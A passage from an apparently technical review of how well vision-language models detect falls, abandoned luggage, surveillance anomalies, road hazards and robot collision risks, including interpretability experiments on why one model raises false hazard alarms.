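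More varied training data improved detection. Combining all the staged datasets raised the F1 for the fallen state from 16.6, with CMDFall alone, to 39.4, even though CMDFall supplied most of the combined hours. Adding a small set of accident videos, about a tenth of the collection, to the staged and synthetic data raised F1 from 41.0 to 53.6. Even then, the detector missed 43% of the fallen clips, and about half of its "fallen" answers were wrong.

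In Schneider and colleagues' tests on staged data, the detector trained only on synthetic clips recognised 2.6% of the fallen clips in UP-Fall and none in OCCU. These results don't support their conclusion that detectors trained on synthetic clips recognise the fallen state best across different kinds of footage. The synthetic clips resemble the accident videos more than they do a laboratory, partly because both contain many outdoor scenes. A care home may resemble neither the accident videos nor a laboratory.

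Easy tests can hide this weakness completely. An individual developer's model card on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, gives an extreme example, although nobody has reviewed the results. The developer trained three sizes of one small VLM to detect falls. The smallest, with 256 million parameters, found every fall in an easy staged test and raised no false alarms, but it found only 13% of the falls in web accident videos. The largest, with 2.2 billion, found 90% in the easy test and 83% in the accident videos. Anyone choosing between them on the easy test would have picked the wrong model. (The card gives no false-alarm rate for the accident videos, so the 83% may have come at a high price.)

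Very small tests have the same problem. Researchers working on socially assistive robots compared several methods on 40 videos of single people, 20 with a fall and 20 without. Their zero-shot method, which matched each video against a set of written prompts, found all 20 falls but raised three false alarms, for an accuracy of 92.5%. A simple classifier trained on the same model's internal features got all 40 right. Three trained detectors that work from joint positions scored between 97.5% and 100%. The difference between 92.5% and 97.5% is two videos, and a method that misses about one fall in seven could still find all 20 by chance.

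Ryu and Jung (2026), in *From zero-target transfer to target-site personalization*, ran a harder comparison on 2,697 short clips from nine fall datasets. They held out each dataset in turn, so that every detector faced cameras and rooms absent from its training. Their skeleton-based detector had an average AUROC of 0.80, but only 0.58 on outdoor surveillance footage of staged collapses, little better than guessing. The software that locates joints found no body in more than a quarter of all frames. Three VLMs with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 0.82 to 0.94 without training on falls and 0.91 to 0.96 after training on the other eight datasets. VideoMAE reached 0.95 under the same conditions, so the larger models again had no clear advantage at recognising the fall itself.

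Some staged footage was harder for these VLMs than videos of real accidents. Without further training, InternVL3.5-8B had an AUROC of 0.98 on web videos of accidents and 0.84 on the staged outdoor surveillance footage. A likely reason is that people who film accidents tend to keep the victim in the middle of the frame, whereas a surveillance camera may show a small, distant figure. If so, good results on web videos could overstate how well a model would work with a fixed camera.

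An AUROC of 0.84 also overstates how well a model would work in practice. Ryu and Jung took a larger sample of the surveillance footage and set each model's threshold so that about 1% of the windows without a new fall would raise an alarm. InternVL3.5-8B then detected 51% of the falls before training and 52% after it, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B detected 8% before and 30% after. These figures are optimistic because Ryu and Jung set and tested the thresholds on the same windows. A false-alarm rate of 1% is also still far too high for continuous monitoring.

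Adjusting the default threshold can fix some errors without changing the model. Ryu and Jung chose a new threshold for one untrained model, LLaVA-OneVision, based on the spread of its scores on unlabelled clips, which raised the average of its sensitivity and specificity from 0.69 to about 0.81.

### Calling a fallen person a new fall

Ryu and Jung asked a simpler question than Schneider and colleagues, which was whether the frames show an actual fall or collapse. Their definition counts a person already on the ground as a non-fall, but the models sometimes labelled such a person as a fall. On the surveillance footage, the three trained VLMs still reported a fall in 8% to 15% of windows more than two minutes after the fall had ended. Every model had a higher false-alarm rate after the fall than before it, at both thresholds and with or without training. The median ratio of the rate after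 the fall to the rate before it was 8.6.

On UP-Fall, by contrast, the models called nearly every fallen person "lying". The difference may come from the answer choices. Models usually choose "lying" when it is an option, but when they can only choose between a fall and a non-fall, they sometimes treat a body on the ground as evidence of a fall.

Whether this counts as an error depends on the system's purpose. A second alarm about the same person is a duplicate if the system is counting falls, but a useful second chance if it is meant to prevent a long lie, especially if it missed the descent. But a model that responds in 8% to 15% of windows does not dependably detect people on the floor, and nobody should rely on it as a backup without separately measuring how well it detects them.

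### Would more footage settle it?

Video of the person going down should show whether they fell in most cases, but a longer clip helps only if it includes that moment. Ten minutes of video that starts with the person already on the ground can show that they have not got up, but it may never show whether they fell.

Schneider and colleagues did not vary the length of their clips, so they did not directly measure how much a VLM would gain from longer clips. When a labelled stretch was shorter than two seconds, they filled the clip with neighbouring footage. Labelled stretches in the accident videos last 2.4 seconds on average, so many of the "fallen" clips probably include the end of the fall or the start of the recovery. UP-Fall, by contrast, has long stretches of people lying still after a fall. The VLMs recognised 20% of fallen people in the accident videos and none in UP-Fall. This is consistent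 with neighbouring footage helping, but the two datasets differ in many other ways.

Two seconds of video can also be enough in a familiar setting. VideoMAE also takes only 16 frames at a time, but after training on the staged datasets it recognised 88% of the fallen clips in UP-Fall. It may have learned how actors in that laboratory land, or where they land. Those clues don't carry over to the accident videos, where the version trained on UP-Fall alone recognised 1.6% of fallen people.

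A model may not use the descent even when the clip includes it. Ryu and Jung moved an eight-frame window along each clip, so that the models saw more of what came before or after the middle. In five of the six averaged results, the models separated falls from other clips best when the window covered the later part, and got steadily worse as it moved earlier. This suggests that they rely heavily on the person ending up on the ground. A model that works this way would have trouble telling a fall from someone lying down on purpose, even if the clip showed the whole movement. The evidence is indirect, because moving the window also changed the harmless clips, and the pattern was not consistent in every dataset.

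The most promising use of earlier footage is to keep a record of events. If a system detects a fall and then finds the same person on the floor, it can treat them as fallen until they get up, without judging their posture afresh in every clip. Ryu and Jung propose tracking new falls and continued time on the floor separately, but have not tested such a system. Any errors by the fall detector would carry over into the record. In OmniFall, the two main VLMs recognised 85% to 88% of falls when given clips cut around the right moment, but a deployed system would have to find that moment itself.

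When the video doesn't show the person falling, a timer that tracks how long they have been on the floor can partly compensate. Someone who has been on a kitchen floor for twenty minutes should be checked on whether they fell or not. The same rule would produce constant false alarms in a bedroom or a yoga studio, so the operator would need to set it for each room.

### Older people and larger models

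The accident videos only approximate the falls that matter most in care. They overrepresent spectacular falls and include only falls that are easy to see, whereas an older person may slide slowly from a chair behind a table. In Ryu and Jung's study, Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed a gradual collapse beside a chair both before and after training. The staged datasets don't solve this problem, because the healthy actors in them tend to stand up again at once.

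Schneider and colleagues trained VideoMAE on generated clips of adults up to the age of 64 and tested it on generated clips of toddlers, children and people over 65. Its sensitivity to falls dropped markedly. This suggests that models trained only on younger adults may miss more falls in other age groups, although generated old people may not move like real ones.

Tests on real patients are scarce because falls are rare. In *Exposure-Normalized Bed and Chair Fall Rates via Continuous AI Monitoring*, Gabriel, Rehani and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 293,000 hours of monitoring in a hospital system, mostly to study where patients fall from. They linked 40 confirmed falls to those hours, or about one every 7,300 hours, but the count would exclude any fall that the monitoring system missed. In a side experiment, they gave clips of confirmed events to three Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash,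 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The main comparison uses the 42 clips that all three models processed, of which 38 show a fall and four do not. That is enough for a rough estimate of sensitivity but far too few harmless clips to estimate false alarms, because even a model that got all four right could have a false-alarm rate of 50%. The models also had to identify where the patient had been and when the fall happened, but they did not have to determine whether a person on the floor had fallen or lain down.

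The 8-billion-parameter models in OmniFall are well behind the strongest models of 2026, so stronger models could score higher. But the results don't show that larger models would solve the problem. In the tests by Schneider and colleagues, the F1 for the fallen state rose from 8 to 29 between the 2-billion and 8-billion versions of Qwen3-VL, while for InternVL3.5 it was 40 at 2 billion, 10 at 4 billion and 31 at 8 billion. A few lines of definitions can also shift the score by more than 20 points, so comparing sizes with a single prompt is a poor guide to what larger models can do. Junca and Junca tested a newer commercial model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, but they used thermal video and asked only about the fall. A useful test of the strongest models would give them the definitions and ordinary camera footage of older people who fell and of others who lay down on purpose, showing each clip with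 and without the minute before it.

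## Video tests of unattended items and other rare events

Computer-vision researchers had rules and test footage for detecting abandoned luggage long before VLMs existed. For the PETS 2006 workshop challenge, actors left bags in a busy British railway station while four cameras filmed them. *Detecting Abandoned Luggage Items in a Public Space* (Smith, Quelhas and Gatica-Perez, 2006) explains the challenge's rules. The owner is the person who brings the bag into the scene. The bag is attended while the owner is within two metres, unattended once the owner is further away than that, and abandoned once the owner is more than three metres away. A system should give a warning after the bag has been unattended for 30 seconds and an alarm after it has been abandoned for 30 seconds.

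The other classic collection, i-LIDS, comes from the Centre for Applied Science and Technology (CAST), part of the UK Home Office. CAST's user guide, *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems*, defines an object as abandoned when its owner puts it down, leaves a marked detection area without it, and has still not returned to it after more than 60 seconds. The guide sets no distance. A traveller who walks five metres away from a bag and reads the departures board for a minute has abandoned it under the PETS rule, but not under the i-LIDS rule if the board is inside the detection area.

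### Finding the bag, the owner and the time apart

Conventional systems turn such a rule into a series of measurements. Smith and colleagues' system uses one of the four cameras. A tracker draws a box around anything that differs from the empty background, without distinguishing people from luggage. The system treats small boxes that hardly move and last a long time as likely bags. To find the owner, it goes back to when the bag appeared. A person carrying a bag usually gets a single box, which splits in two as they walk away from the bag, so the system treats the box that moves off as the owner. It then converts both positions into points on the station floor, measures the distance between them and counts the frames.

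The system raised an alarm in five of the six scenes that should have triggered one, usually within about a second of the right time, and correctly raised none in the seventh scene. However, Smith and colleagues had to set some parameters using the test scenes, because PETS supplied no training footage. The system also discards any bag whose owner it can't find, so it would ignore a suitcase left before the footage began.

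In the scene the system missed, the owner puts down a suitcase, another actor joins him, and the owner leaves while the other actor stays. The system mistook the other actor for the owner. This is an error under the PETS rule, but a security guard might assume the two were friends and one was minding the other's case.

In *Robust abandoned object detection integrating wide area visual surveillance and social context*, Ferryman, Hogg and colleagues (2013) measured how much such assumptions matter. They filmed actors with four cameras and counted the alarms a perfect system would raise under three rules. All three rules used a distance of 2.5 metres and a time of only four seconds.

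| A bag is unattended when | Correct alarms in the same footage |
| --- | --- |
| nobody is near it | 71 |
| its owner is not near it | 143 |
| neither its owner nor anyone in the owner's group is near it | 107 |

The number of real events therefore doubles if bystanders no longer count as attendants. To apply the group rule, the system inferred who was together from how people walked around one another. It found 39 of the 107 events, a sensitivity of 36%, and 59% of its alarms were real. Ferryman and colleagues judged this performance too poor for deployment and mainly blamed the tracking, which failed when people overlapped in the picture.

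Neural networks later improved some of these steps. *Real-Time Deep Learning Method for Abandoned Luggage Detection in Video* (Smeureanu and Ionescu, 2018) describes a method that first finds objects that have stopped moving. One network then decides whether an object is luggage, and a second decides whether someone is standing beside it. Measured by frame and averaged over 14 videos from PETS, i-LIDS and a Dublin collection, the method had 97% precision and 85% recall. Without the second network, precision was only 70%. The full method's recall on the i-LIDS videos was only 67%.

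Smeureanu and Ionescu also trained the networks on pictures of suitcases pasted into each camera's background, which raised average recall from 74% to 85%. This is an easy way to get examples of a rare event. But the method does not identify the owner, so an abandoned bag looks attended when a stranger stops beside it.

### What a VLM would need

In one PETS scene, a man walks in about 40 seconds after the start, leans his ski equipment against a wall at about 72 seconds and walks off. The alarm is due at about 111 seconds. A single frame from that moment shows skis against a wall, and a three-second clip shows little more. Sampling one frame per second from his arrival to the alarm would produce about 71 images, and the model would have to follow the same man through them until he left.

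A VLM could do a smaller part of the job, such as reporting whether a frame shows luggage with nobody beside it, while ordinary software times how long the answer stays the same. This applies the "nobody is near it" rule, so any passer-by who stops beside the luggage could reset the timer. Alternatively, a conventional tracker could identify the owner and measure the time, and the VLM could check that the object is luggage. That check might have prevented a false warning in the system by Smith and colleagues, which once mistook a moved rubbish bin for a bag. Both designs are plausible, but they need to be tested.

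Published tests of VLMs on abandoned luggage are hard to find, though some may exist. The models' sensitivity and false-alarm rate on this task are not established. Tests on other surveillance footage are only a partial substitute.

One of these, *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026), tested four VLMs with about 7 billion parameters each on 950 videos from UCF-Crime. The videos cover 13 kinds of event, from shoplifting to explosions, but abandoned items are not among them. The models received one frame per second and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the frame showed fighting. The most reliable model flagged something in more than 66% of the videos and cut reviewing time by more than 85%.

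The 66% should not be read as a sensitivity, because UCF-Crime labels whole videos rather than frames, so a flag may be on the wrong moment. The prompts also named the crime that the video was known to contain, information a live system would not have. The system raised no alert when a model gave an unclear answer, which is reasonable when sorting old footage but risky in a live alarm. Cavasin and colleagues deliberately left out models built for continuous video and acknowledge that single frames may not capture how an event develops.

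### Asking whether anything is abnormal

Video anomaly detection is the broader task of finding unusual events in footage. Conventional systems learn what normal footage looks like and flag departures from it. A VLM can attempt the task zero-shot. *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video* (2025) does this in two stages. A VLM describes the clip in words, and a separate text classifier compares the description with a list of event names. The classifier receives only the description, so if the VLM mentions commuters on a platform but omits an unattended suitcase, the classifier cannot detect it.

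Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's lighter commercial models, to classify video clips directly as anomalous (1) or normal (0). They cut the test videos of two surveillance datasets, ShanghaiTech and CHAD, into clips of one, two or three seconds, and counted a clip as anomalous if any frame in it was. They wrote one prompt themselves and had other language models write 12 more. They ran each prompt with and without a list of the kinds of anomaly in the dataset, such as fighting and theft. The ranges below cover all 13 prompts and all three clip lengths.

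| Dataset | Prompt lists the anomalies | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ShanghaiTech | no | 82–100% | 0.7–18% |
| ShanghaiTech | yes | 77–100% | 7–53% |
| CHAD | no | 90–100% | 1.5–16% |
| CHAD | yes | 85–94% | 7–34% |

Without the list, the model answered "normal" to nearly everything. With the most successful prompt, on three-second ShanghaiTech clips, adding the list raised recall from 4% to 53% and lowered precision from 100% to 81%. F1 rose from 0.09 to 0.64. (The abstract calls this an improvement in the peak F1, but another prompt had already reached 0.29 without the list.)

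The perfect precision seems to rest on only about 14 alarms, since the published percentages fit a test with about 315 anomalous three-second clips and recall was 4%. With so few alarms, the true precision could easily be as low as 81%, and the list may not have lowered precision at all.

The precision also can't be converted into a false-alarm rate, because Yao and colleagues do not report how many clips were normal. If 40% of the three-second clips were anomalous, the best prompt wrongly flagged about 8% of the normal ones. If 10% were anomalous, it wrongly flagged about 1.4%. A single camera produces 28,800 three-second clips a day, so even the lower rate would mean about 400 false alarms a day, although the model flagged too few anomalies on the benchmark.

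Yao and colleagues conclude that the model can recognise the events but needs to be told which ones to look for. That is a reasonable explanation for the cases that the list recovered, and the list's effect resembles that of defining "fallen" in OmniFall. Their conclusion doesn't explain why the model still missed 47% of the anomalous clips on ShanghaiTech and 66% on CHAD with the best prompts. Some of the original misses also come from prompts that did not describe the place or its rules, even though Yao and colleagues point out that running is normal in a park and suspicious in a restricted area.

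The tendency to answer "normal" is the opposite of the over-warning on VERI, even though one of the models tested there, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is closely related to this one. The most likely reason is that real incidents on surveillance footage are often small, blurred or ambiguous, unlike those in VERI's pictures. The questions also differed, with VERI's about danger and this test's about abnormal behaviour. It would therefore be wrong to say that VLMs generally over-warn or generally under-warn.

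Lengthening clips from one second to three raised F1 by up to 0.17 on ShanghaiTech but made little difference on CHAD. An operator could easily add "abandoned luggage" to the list of anomalies, but a three-second clip would be too short to show that a bag had been abandoned.

### Road hazards that are on no list

A list of anomalies covers only events that someone anticipated. COOOL, short for Challenge of Out-of-Label, tests driving systems on hazards outside the usual object categories. Its three tasks are to detect when the driver reacts, identify the hazardous object and describe it.

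The entry in *Zero-shot hazard identification in Autonomous Driving* (2025) came second out of 32 teams and reduced the relative error by 33% compared with the baseline methods. It used a VLM, Molmo, only for the descriptions. To detect the driver's reaction, it looked for abrupt changes in the motion of the image and of the boxes around objects. To identify the hazard, it combined an object's proximity with the output of an image classifier. Its high ranking is therefore weak evidence that a VLM can notice an unfamiliar hazard. Most monitoring systems, such as a camera in an empty hallway, also lack the clue of a driver's reaction, which shows that a person has already noticed the danger.

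*Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection* (2025) gives the VLM a larger role. Its pipeline uses a VLM and a language model to identify the hazard, then uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that measures how well a text fits an image, to match that answer to a marked object. The researchers added written descriptions of the hazards to COOOL and scored answers by cosine similarity, which compares two texts after converting each to a vector. This suits hazards without a fixed name, because "deer" and "large brown animal" can both earn credit. But a description that puts the deer beside the road may also score well when the deer is in the road, a difference that matters to a driver.

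### Warning a robot before a collision

A safety monitor should ideally raise the alarm before anyone is hurt. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested whether vision-language models can do this, using 25 recordings of mobile robots, some indoors and some in outdoor crowds. The recordings contain 34,912 frames, each labelled safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe using the robot's sensor data. In one of the three sets of recordings, a frame is unsafe if the robot touches something or a pedestrian is less than 0.6 metres away, and potentially unsafe if a pedestrian is between 0.6 and 1.2 metres away.

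Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision) had to choose one of the three labels. They received between 2 and 32 consecutive frames, either alone or with written data on the robot's motion and its distance from obstacles.

Qwen2.5-VL was the most accurate. With images alone, it labelled 72% to 73% of frames correctly, but a program that always answered "safe" would score 71.6%. No model recognised more than 1.06% of the unsafe frames (about 15 of 1,419) in any configuration.

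The prompt's wording may again explain part of this. It defined "unsafe" as contact, collision, extreme proximity or an unavoidable collision, and gave no distances. A model could reasonably call a pedestrian half a metre away "potentially unsafe" and be wrong under the sensor rule. Poor visual perception is unlikely to be the whole problem, because recall stayed at or below 1.06% even when the models received the measured distance to obstacles as text.

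Farooq and colleagues then asked whether the answer "potentially unsafe" came early enough to prevent each of 86 unsafe events. They calculated the minimum warning time from the robot's speed:

T(required) = T(reaction) + T(braking) + T(safety margin)

A warning that comes later than this minimum is too late, and one that comes more than a set interval before it is too early. Any warning in between is actionable. For example, if a robot needs two seconds in all and the interval is five seconds, a warning is actionable between two and seven seconds before the event. The table shows three of the configurations with a five-second interval.

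| Outcome, of 86 events | InternVL, 2 frames | InternVL, 6 frames | Qwen2.5-VL, 6 frames and sensor data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actionable | 19 | 18 | 15 |
| Too early | 49 | 51 | 51 |
| Too late | 11 | 15 | 12 |
| Missed | 7 | 2 | 8 |

InternVL with six frames gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events (98%), but a monitor that warned constantly would reach 100%. The analysis starts from the unsafe events, so it does not count warnings that no event followed. The same configuration mislabelled 46% of all frames, which suggests that many of its warnings were false. The share of actionable warnings is more informative, and it never exceeded 22%. This share is still hard to interpret, because the definition does not specify how to time a warning that continues until the event. If only its start counts, a warning that began ten seconds before the event is "too early" even though it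 is still active when the robot needs to brake.

The models' confidence was not a reliable way to filter the warnings. Qwen2.5-VL tended to be more confident when it was right, with a correlation of about 0.3 on images alone. InternVL, which warned of more events, was more confident when it was wrong, with a correlation of about −0.5 on 26 to 32 frames without sensor data.

Giving the models a longer history did not reliably help either. InternVL produced the most actionable warnings with two frames, while Qwen2.5-VL was somewhat more accurate at classifying frames with about 30 frames of history when it also had sensor data. Farooq and colleagues could not consistently test more than 32 frames because the models ran out of memory.

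### Events that last for minutes

A test can have many frames but few events, because one long event fills many frames. The robot study has almost 35,000 frames but only 86 unsafe events. The 14 luggage videos that Smeureanu and Ionescu used contain 42,869 frames, which is less than half an hour at 25 frames per second. In the PETS test, detecting five alarms out of six is compatible with a true sensitivity from 36% to over 99%. Such tests can show that a method works in principle, or expose a flaw such as confusing the owner with a companion, but they can't establish how often it will miss a bag. Half an hour of footage also gives almost no information about how many false alarms to expect over a month.

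Scoring clips separately also hides errors that matter in a control room. Suppose a suitcase meets the definition of abandoned for ten minutes, and a VLM starts reporting it only after five. On three-second clips, its recall is 50%. CAST scores whole events and allows a system ten seconds to raise the alarm once the definition is met, so the suitcase would count as missed.

Now suppose the VLM correctly reports the suitcase in all 200 clips. Its recall by clip is perfect, but the i-LIDS scoring gives it one detection and about a hundred false alarms, because any alarm after the first ten seconds is false, with at most one counted every five seconds. An operator needs only one alert for the suitcase, so the software around the VLM has to keep a record of what the VLM has already reported.

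The i-LIDS score also changes with the system's purpose. It uses a weighted F1, in which r is recall, p is precision and α sets the importance of recall:

F1 = (α + 1) × r × p / (r + α × p)

For abandoned baggage, α is 0.35 when a person must respond to each alarm immediately, and 35 when the system only selects footage to record for later analysis. The examples below are invented.

| Recall | Precision | Score for live alarms | Score for recording |
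| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 50% | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| 50% | 90% | 0.75 | 0.51 |

A control room would choose the system that misses half the bags, because staff soon stop responding to alarms that are usually false. An investigator who can skip irrelevant recordings would choose the other system despite its false alarms.

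## Controlled experiments on why the models err

Benchmarks show how often a model is wrong, but different faults can produce the same wrong answer. Suppose a model answers HAZARD to a photograph of a worker standing well clear of an excavator. It may have failed to detect the worker or the excavator. It may have detected both but not how far apart they are. Or it may have detected the distance too, but still answered HAZARD because it has learned to associate workers and excavators with danger. This is a co-occurrence prior, a tendency to answer based on which things appear together rather than how they are arranged.

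The remedy depends on the cause of the error. A better vision encoder helps if the model misses objects, and training on spatial relations helps if it misses their arrangement. Neither would do much if the model defaults to a habitual answer. An experimenter can tell these causes apart by moving the worker, keeping the rest of the picture the same, and recording both the answer and the model's internal state.

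| Explanation | Objects detectable inside the model | Distance detectable inside the model | Effect of moving the worker closer | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed the objects | weakly | no | little or none | missed hazard |
| Missed the arrangement | yes | no | no consistent change | either |
| Answered from habit | yes | yes | score rises, answer often stays the same | false alarm |

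### One worker in two places

Zhou ran this experiment on photographs from ConstructionSite-10K. Software cut one worker out of each photograph, erased everyone else and filled the gaps with plausible ground. It then pasted the same worker back twice, once near the excavator and once far from it, at about the same height in the picture. The near image counts as a hazard and the far image as safe. Only 80 of the first 500 pairs passed a manual check, mainly because many workers were too small to identify. Pasting those workers back at a larger size rescued another 271. (Zhou gives the total as 355, although these two numbers add up to 351.)

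Zhou splits the score S from the opening section, which gives the answer HAZARD whenever it is above zero, into parts:

S(x) = b + Δr(x) + ε(x)

Here r(x) is 1 if the worker in image x is near the excavator and 0 if far away. The offset b is the average score of the far images, Δ is the average rise in score when the worker is near, and ε is the part of the score due to anything else particular to the image.

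With b = 0.7 and Δ = 0.6, which are close to the values for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the far image in an average scene (ε = 0) scores 0.7 and the near image scores 1.3. The model ranks them correctly but answers HAZARD to both. Raising the threshold to 1 corrects this pair but affects other scenes differently, as these invented examples show.

| Scene | ε | Far score | Near score | Result at threshold 0 | Result at threshold 1 |
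| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | false alarm | both right |
| Calm-looking | −0.9 | −0.2 | 0.4 | both right | missed hazard |
| Dangerous-looking | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.1 | false alarm | false alarm |

In all three scenes, the near image scores higher than the far one, but no single threshold classifies both images correctly in every scene because scores differ between scenes by more than 0.6.

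The two models that Zhou tested behaved much like this.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3.5-8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs with near scored above far | 79% | 73% |
| Near scenes called hazardous | 85% | 100% |
| Far scenes called hazardous | 74% | 100% |
| Offset b | 0.68 | 8.03 |
| Shift Δ | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| AUROC of the answer score | 0.68 | 0.63 |

Qwen got both images right in only 47 pairs and answered HAZARD to both in 253. It called 66% of the scenes hazardous even in the quarter where the worker was farthest away, at 3.5 to 20.6 times the excavator's apparent size. Some of the alarms at closer range might be justified, since a worker just outside the danger zone could soon step into it.

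Zhou focuses mainly on the ratio of b to Δ, which is 1.1 for Qwen and 7.8 for InternVL. The ratio explains the models' default answers well, including why InternVL never answered SAFE, but it is less informative about how good the models could be with a better threshold. InternVL's offset is about twelve times Qwen's, but the two models' scores rank the images almost equally well, because an offset shared by all images doesn't affect ranking. The variation between scenes (ε) relative to the small shift Δ limits the ranking. Even at the best threshold for Qwen, its sensitivity and specificity averaged only 0.65.

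### Reading the distance from inside the model

Zhou tested whether the models had encoded the distance by using probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a fact about a picture from the numbers inside the network. If a probe works on new pictures, those numbers contain the fact in some form. Zhou kept both images of each pair in the same set, either training or test, so that a probe could not succeed by memorising scenes.

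In Qwen, separate probes detected the presence of a worker or an excavator almost perfectly. Probes for whether the worker was near or far reached an AUROC of 0.82 in Qwen and 0.91 in InternVL, well above that of the models' own answer scores. Both models therefore had information about the worker's position that they hardly used in their answers.

Zhou used the probes to sort Qwen's 263 false alarms. In 154 of them, the probes correctly indicated the worker, the excavator and the distance, but Qwen still answered wrongly. The distance probe was wrong in 47, an object probe missed an object in 22, and the remaining 40 went into a residual category. Habit is therefore the leading explanation for these false alarms, but probably not the only one.

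Qwen's direct answers were worse than the probes'. Asked whether an excavator was visible, it said yes for 98% of the images. It confirmed the worker in only 62%, and more often in near images (69%) than in far ones (55%). When generating text freely, it answered HAZARD to 76% of far images, so in at least a fifth of far images it reported danger to a worker it did not confirm. Zhou argues that overlooking the worker can't explain false alarms, because a model that misses the worker has no reason to raise one. That seems right, but if workers near the machine are easier to recognise, part of Δ may reflect better recognition rather than any sense of distance.

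### Taking the worker away

Zhou also scored each scene without a worker. Qwen answered HAZARD for 11% of these scenes, 76% with a worker far away and 85% with the worker close. Adding a distant worker raised the score by 1.48, and moving that worker into the danger zone raised it by another 0.62. The worker's presence therefore affected the score 2.4 times as much as the worker's position, which is what defines the hazard.

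For InternVL the ratio was 3.2, but co-occurrence explains its errors less well, because an excavator with no worker was usually enough for it to answer HAZARD when asked about danger. InternVL called every empty scene hazardous, and these scenes scored 4.77 on average, more than half of the 8.03 for scenes with a distant worker. It also answered HAZARD for 92% of unedited photographs with an excavator and no worker, compared with 52% of those with a worker and no excavator.

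The words describing the danger did not create the offset. When Zhou blanked out all the task words in Qwen's prompt, the average far score rose from 1.03 to 4.15, and the difference between near and far almost vanished. The description seems to have reduced a general tendency to answer HAZARD. The baseline was unstable, since Qwen labelled 78% of far scenes hazardous in the same low-resolution set-up and 88% after Zhou added a neutral sentence to the prompt.

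### Trying to remove the habit

If a few components inside the model caused the errors, disabling those components should reduce the false alarms. Zhou tested this by disabling eight of the 784 attention heads in Qwen's language model. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and Zhou chose the eight whose attention to the image differed most between near and far scenes. The difference in score between near and far scenes fell by about 11%, while the far scores did not change. Disabling the heads therefore slightly weakened the useful signal without reducing the offset.

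Disabling attention heads associated with false alarms raised specificity by 15 percentage points but lowered sensitivity by 10, and moving the decision threshold would have worked as well. After Zhou excluded heads that also carried information about distance, disabling the newly selected heads lowered specificity by about 6 points. In 101 tests on single neurons, specificity never changed by more than about 5 points in either direction. Zhou concludes that the tendency to raise false alarms is spread across the network, although a model may also route information around a disabled part.

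One intervention did beat a change of threshold. The distance probe first read Qwen's internal state. If it gave less than a 25% chance that the worker was near, Zhou shifted that state in a direction that lowered the hazard score, and otherwise left it alone. Specificity rose to 0.58 at a sensitivity of 0.78. Moving the threshold to the same sensitivity gives a specificity of 0.36, so the gain from 0.36 to 0.58 comes from using the model's own information about distance. (The untouched model had a specificity of 0.22 and a sensitivity of 0.86.)

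Correcting Qwen's answer works as a demonstration but is a poor design for a product, because the probe alone had a higher average of sensitivity and specificity (0.75) than the corrected answer (0.68). None of the corrections changed any of InternVL's answers.

### The same model on unedited photographs

Pasting workers into photographs may leave traces, so Zhou tested Qwen on 140 unedited photographs. In 70 of them, human annotators had judged that a worker was inside the excavator's operating radius. The other 70 also showed a worker and an excavator, but without a violation. Qwen reported 65 of the 70 violations and cleared only 8 of the 70 safe scenes, for a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 11%. Its score separated the two groups only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.56).

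The false alarms therefore occur in real photographs too, but the explanation for them held up less well. The probe that had read distance well in edited scenes had an AUROC of 0.52 on the real ones, about the same as guessing. Zhou attributes this to the probe, which was trained on single, upright workers on level ground, whereas the real photographs included crowds, partly hidden people and varied viewpoints. The probe may also have learned to detect people near the edge of the frame rather than distance, because the editing software tended to put the far worker as far away as the picture allowed.

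Nobody has shown that Qwen encodes the distance in real photographs but fails to use it. It may not encode the distance in cluttered scenes, in which case better spatial training would help. A new probe trained on real photographs could test this, though 70 violations are few to train on.

Another readout, which predicts whether the scene looks hazardous in general, did better on the real photographs (AUROC 0.79). That figure may be too high because the training and test sets probably overlap. Zhou appears to have trained this readout on a set that includes 50 violations from ConstructionSite-10K, and the test contains all 70 of the collection's violations.

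### Scarce examples and unusual combinations

A simpler explanation for missed hazards is that the model had too few examples of them in training. The best-known evidence comes from *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024), which compared how often 4,029 concepts occur in public training sets with how well 34 models (10 versions of CLIP and 24 image generators) performed on them. Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the count, so if going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples adds ten points, gaining another ten takes 100,000 examples in total.

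Udandarao and colleagues removed from one training set the 50 million pictures most similar to the test pictures, and models still did better on common concepts. This suggests that near-copies of the test pictures alone do not explain the trend. However, none of the models they tested answers questions, and knowing how often objects appear in the training data is little help in predicting whether a model will recognise a hazard that consists of familiar objects in a dangerous arrangement.

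Later work examined combinations. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) tested CLIP on pictures that combine known objects in ways absent from its training data, and found that it did better when the individual objects were common. By contrast, Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, showed that even a common object becomes harder to recognise in unusual company. They measured how strongly two words go together in captions by their pointwise mutual information:

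PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))]

Suppose "worker" appears in one caption in 1,000 and "excavator" in one in 10,000. By chance, they would appear together in one caption in 10 million. If they actually appear together in one in 100,000, that is 100 times as often as they would by chance, and the PMI is log 100. A pair that appears together less often than it would by chance has a negative PMI.

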